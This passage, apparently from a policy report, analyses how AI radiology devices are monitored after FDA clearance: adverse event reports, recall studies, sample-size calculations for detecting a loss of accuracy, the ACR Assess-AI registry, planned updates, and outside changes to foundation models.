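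Better reporting forms would solve only part of the problem. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 turn out to have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, but the software badly overestimates the group's risk. Doctors may also ignore a triage tool they find useless, so nobody has a reason to file a report. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to their training data, the conditions of use and the software's performance.

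*Benefit-Risk Reporting* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices it examined, a lower rate than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Missed findings are hard to notice and report, so the lower rate is weak evidence that AI devices are safer.

### Recalls

In a recall, the maker may remove a product from use or correct it where it is, for example with a software fix or a new warning. Two studies have linked recalls of AI devices to the evidence available at clearance.

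| | *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |
| Recall risk when evidence was lacking | Odds 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Rate 1.39 times as high (0.84 to 3.52) |

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* counted 182 recall events across 60 devices, with each pairing of a device and a recall number counted as one event. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and delays or lost functions caused 44. The 43% figure is a share of events, and only about 3.4% of all the devices had a recall in their first year. Many of the devices had been on sale only briefly, so any later recalls had not happened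 yet. Even so, the study puts the share of early recalls at about double the rate for 510(k) devices generally.

In the same study, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after the team adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. This finding is harder to interpret because the team did not adjust for whether the product included hardware. A CT scanner with AI image processing, for example, might have no clinical study behind it and also be recalled for a mechanical fault.

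Ren and colleagues found that makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined hardware with software, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Recalls were also more common among devices with no clinical study (7.8%) or no information about one (7.2%) than among devices with a study (2.6%). When the team analysed these and other characteristics together, missing information was associated with an estimated recall rate 1.39 times as high, though the interval around that estimate included no difference. The team still counted this as evidence of higher risk, because its rule required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. The two studies also share most of their devices, so the second can't independently confirm the first. A link between weak evidence and recalls is plausible, but these studies don't establish it for imaging software.

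A recall depends on somebody noticing a fault and the maker acting on it, so a product that has never been recalled may be safe or may have faults that nobody has found. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in *Early Recalls* but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The study suggests that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. These companies may also have more customers to notice faults, or larger departments to handle them. Recall records also leave out faults that a maker fixed in an update without calling it a recall.

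Event reports don't cover every recalled device. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, and found nothing about 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

None of these studies sorted devices by the number of findings they cover, so they can't show whether narrow tools or broad models are recalled more often. As with other failures, a bundle of narrow tools would probably have more recalls than a single broad model, but each recall would affect fewer findings.

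### How long a fall in accuracy takes to notice

A hospital that doesn't want to wait for a recall can count its tools' misses. Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%. The number of scans with the finding that the hospital needs is roughly:

```
n = [ (1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.95 − 0.85) ]²
  = about 44
```

The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm near 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in sensitivity. In practice, the hospital would investigate if the tool missed five or more of 44 confirmed cases. A tool that still had 95% sensitivity would miss that many about 7% of the time, and one that had fallen to 85% would do so about 81% of the time.

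The time this takes depends on how common the finding is. The table assumes 2,000 scans a month.

| Scans with the finding | Cases per month | Time to notice a fall to 85% (44 cases) | Time to notice a fall to 90% (150 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 13 days | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1% | 20 | 2.2 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.1% | 2 | 22 months | Over 6 years |

A hospital doing 40 scans a day would need 3.7 months instead of 2.2 for a finding present in 1% of scans. These times apply to each finding separately, whether the hospital uses eleven narrow tools or one model with eleven outputs.

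Monitoring eleven findings also produces more false alarms. If all eleven outputs still have 95% sensitivity and their errors are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one will trigger a false alarm by missing five or more of its 44 cases. To reduce that risk to about 5%, the hospital would need a stricter rule and about 76 cases of each finding, which would take nearly four months to collect at 1% prevalence.

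A fault that affects every finding is much easier to detect. Eleven findings, each present in 1% of scans, give 220 cases a month between them, so the hospital could pool them and collect 44 in about six days. Pooling is useful for a model with a shared base, and for a bundle when a new scanner affects every tool. But if only the appendicitis output's sensitivity falls to 85%, the combined sensitivity drops by less than one point, and the hospital would need about 17 months to notice the fault in the combined figure. It should therefore track both the combined figure and each finding.

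All of these calculations need confirmed cases, including those the software missed. Counting alerts takes less work because nobody has to know the right answers. A tool with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 95% would flag about 59 of 2,000 scans if 1% had the finding. If its false alarms doubled, the total would rise to about 98, and staff could see that within a month. If its sensitivity fell to 85%, the total would drop by only two, well within the normal variation from month to month. Counting alerts therefore won't reveal most losses of sensitivity, though it would have revealed the jump in Mia's recall rate in Grampian.

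### The American College of Radiology's registry

Few hospitals have the staff to check thousands of scans by hand. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that ten of its participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. Participants often checked results by comparing them manually with radiology reports. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into use, noted in *State of the AI* that few practical accounts of monitoring exist.

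Assess-AI, a registry the American College of Radiology launched in November 2024, automates the comparison. A hospital removes most identifying data, then submits each AI result with the radiologist's report, scan details and some patient information. A language model checks whether the report describes a particular finding, such as bleeding in the brain. The registry calculates how often the language model's answer agrees with the AI tool's output, and the hospital can track this rate by scanner and software version.

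The American College of Radiology updates its agreement reports monthly, and each is specific to one use and algorithm, according to its *Assess AI Report User Guide*. A local reviewer can open a disputed case and look at the scan, its report and the AI output together (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026, *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*). The college's *Assess-AI FAQs* lists fees from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of locations and radiologists.

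The college calls the language model's answers "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that such models make mistakes. Even a small error rate matters when a finding is rare. For example, suppose 20 of 2,000 head scans show bleeding and an AI tool finds 19 of those 20. If the language model misreads 2% of the reports, it will record bleeding in about 40 patients who have none. The AI tool will correctly leave nearly all of those scans unflagged, so the registry will show about 40 misses, only one of them real, and a sensitivity of 33% instead of 95%. Someone therefore has to review the disagreements, and the American College of Radiology (2025) told the FDA in its comments that automated monitoring needs experts to check disputed cases.

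The radiologist may also have seen the AI result before writing the report, which is harder to correct for. A radiologist who trusts the tool too much will agree with it more often, so the registry will show higher agreement even though neither has become more accurate. A hospital could reduce this bias by having another expert read a random sample of the scans without seeing the AI output.

By 2026 the registry covered twelve uses, according to the college's announcement of its practice guideline, but none of the eleven findings that Aidoc's abdominal model detects. The college says that 2,321 facilities use ACR Connect, the software that sends data to the registry, but other programmes use the same software, so this isn't the number of hospitals in Assess-AI. The college's public accounts describe how the registry works but don't give pooled accuracy figures. Coombs and colleagues, for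 instance, describe a hypothetical case in which a hospital traces a drop in agreement to a scanner upgrade.

Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) showed that monitoring on a national scale is feasible. They used a language model to read reports for 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American practices over six months. Aidoc's bleeding tool had flagged 13,569 of the scans, or 4.1%. Together, the practices averaged about 55,000 scans a month, enough to collect 44 cases of a finding present in only 0.1% of scans in less than four weeks. A single practice averaged about 1,500 scans a month and would have needed more than two years. As with pooled acceptance tests, though, a national average could hide a problem at one hospital.

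### Planned updates

Makers also change their products deliberately. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new 510(k). A maker can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, sets out the tests and results required for each one, and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then release any listed change that passes its tests. Covington notes that such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

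A plan for an appendicitis tool might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, as long as sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of test scans stayed above agreed limits. Hospitals would get the improvement sooner. But the public summary from the original clearance might describe a version that no longer exists, so a buyer would need to ask for the results of later tests.

If eleven narrow tools are each updated twice a year, their makers have to run 22 tests, one finding per test. A single model with eleven findings also needs 22 tests if it is updated twice a year and both updates change its shared base, because each update means testing all eleven findings. The broad model needs more testing when only one finding needs fixing, unless its design lets the maker change the part that produces, say, the appendicitis score without changing the base.

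Retesting everything is manageable when the list of findings is fixed. The maker already has scans with known answers and can run the old and new versions on all of them. If 30 of 3,080 answers change, experts can concentrate on those 30. The maker needs some new scans from time to time, because repeatedly adjusting a model to pass the same test gradually fits it to those scans. A hospital can reuse the scans from its acceptance test in the same way.

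The bundle is harder for the hospital to monitor. With 22 updates a year, its combination of versions changes about every 17 days. At 2,000 scans a month, the hospital runs about 1,100 scans through each combination, enough to estimate how often it falsely flags a healthy scan but far too few to measure missed cases. The American College of Radiology says that hospitals should reassess a model after each version update and record the version in their monitoring data. One product would need two reassessments a year, each covering eleven findings.

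Rare findings are hard to monitor with either many narrow tools or one general system. Collecting 44 cases of a finding present in 0.1% of scans takes 22 months, so a product that changes every six months will never have enough cases for any one version. For findings this rare, monitoring at one hospital can't replace retesting on stored scans.

### Changes by an outside supplier

A maker can plan its own updates, but some products depend on another company's foundation model. That company may change its model for reasons unrelated to radiology, such as reducing costs or changing which requests the model refuses. A tool that drafts radiology reports could then start leaving out small lung nodules even though its maker had changed nothing.

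This is mainly a problem for open-ended systems that use a rented model. Aidoc's abdominal product, by contrast, is a locked algorithm. A bundle could also be vulnerable if the makers of several of its tools rented the same model, since one change to that model could affect all of those tools on the same day.

In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how makers should detect these changes. Covington says the options include contracts and technical controls. A contract could require the supplier to announce updates and keep an older version available. A maker could also rerun a fixed set of scans every night and compare the results with the previous night's, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. If a model normally gives the same output for the same scan, any difference shows that something has changed. If its wording varies from run to run, the maker has to compare the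 findings in the drafts over many runs.

Nightly tests use the same stored scans each time, so they will detect a new model but not a new scanner or a change in the hospital's patients. A hospital would still have to monitor live cases.

A change control plan works poorly for updates made by another company, because the device maker can't list changes that company hasn't announced. Hall Render describes a possible alternative in which the maker uses the device's original test as a baseline and repeats it after any change. The test would have to cover enough findings to reveal an unexpected loss in performance, which is difficult when nobody can list all of a system's outputs. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA might require anything from a record in the maker's own files to authorisation before release, depending on the change.

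### Monitoring in exchange for premarket evidence

In the discussion paper, the FDA also considers whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if its maker monitored it closely after sale. The maker might repeat benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and recognises that somebody would have to evaluate those systems too.

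Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance and would benefit from a cheaper route, strongly supports relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted, and makers would pay for it while earning money from the product.

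Experience with other devices gives this argument some support. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls, with no major consistent pattern in the recalled devices' features. Premarket evidence evidently didn't identify all the dangerous products, so monitoring is necessary. But the study included only products that had passed FDA review, so it doesn't show that the agency could safely ask for less evidence beforehand.

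The main objection is that patients are exposed to a fault while monitoring is still collecting enough cases to detect it. If 200 hospitals install a tool whose sensitivity is 85% rather than the 95% its maker expected, and each hospital waits for 44 cases before judging it, the tool will miss about 880 more cases than expected. A premarket test on 140 stored scans with the finding would have had about a 99% chance of detecting the difference. If the hospitals pooled their results from the first day, they would see 44 cases within hours, although confirming them would take longer. The argument for the exchange therefore depends heavily on pooled data and a quick response.

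Reviewing samples of draft reports would be slower. If serious errors rose from 0.5% of drafts to 1%, clinicians would need to review about 1,600 drafts to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase. At 50 drafts a month, that would take two years and eight months.

In April 2026, four months before the discussion paper appeared, the FDA cited the limitations of postmarket monitoring when it refused Harrison.ai's petition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The two positions are compatible, since the petition would have ended the review of some products entirely, while in the paper the FDA asks only whether a review could tolerate more uncertainty. Lenz adds that the agency suggested a similar exchange in earlier guidance for other devices but has been reluctant to use it, and that some of the new ideas for control after sale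 may require new legal powers.

It is also unclear who would monitor the devices. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals told the FDA that AI devices need monitoring but that manufacturers should be responsible for it, because many hospitals lack the resources. But manufacturers usually don't have the later patient records that show which cases their software missed. The American College of Radiology wants the FDA to count participation in a qualified registry towards a manufacturer's monitoring duties, which would give manufacturers a reason to help pay for one. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in the FDA's decision.

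A sensible exchange would keep the premarket tests that makers can run on stored scans and leave for monitoring only the questions those tests can't answer, such as whether radiologists stop checking drafts carefully after six months of use. The FDA would also need a way to act if the maker never produced the promised data. *Early Recalls* suggests clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory evidence. If the limit were two years, a hospital that performed 2,000 scans a month would need about 22 months of it to collect 44 cases of a finding present in 0.1% of scans. Twenty such hospitals sharing their data would collect that many in just over a month.
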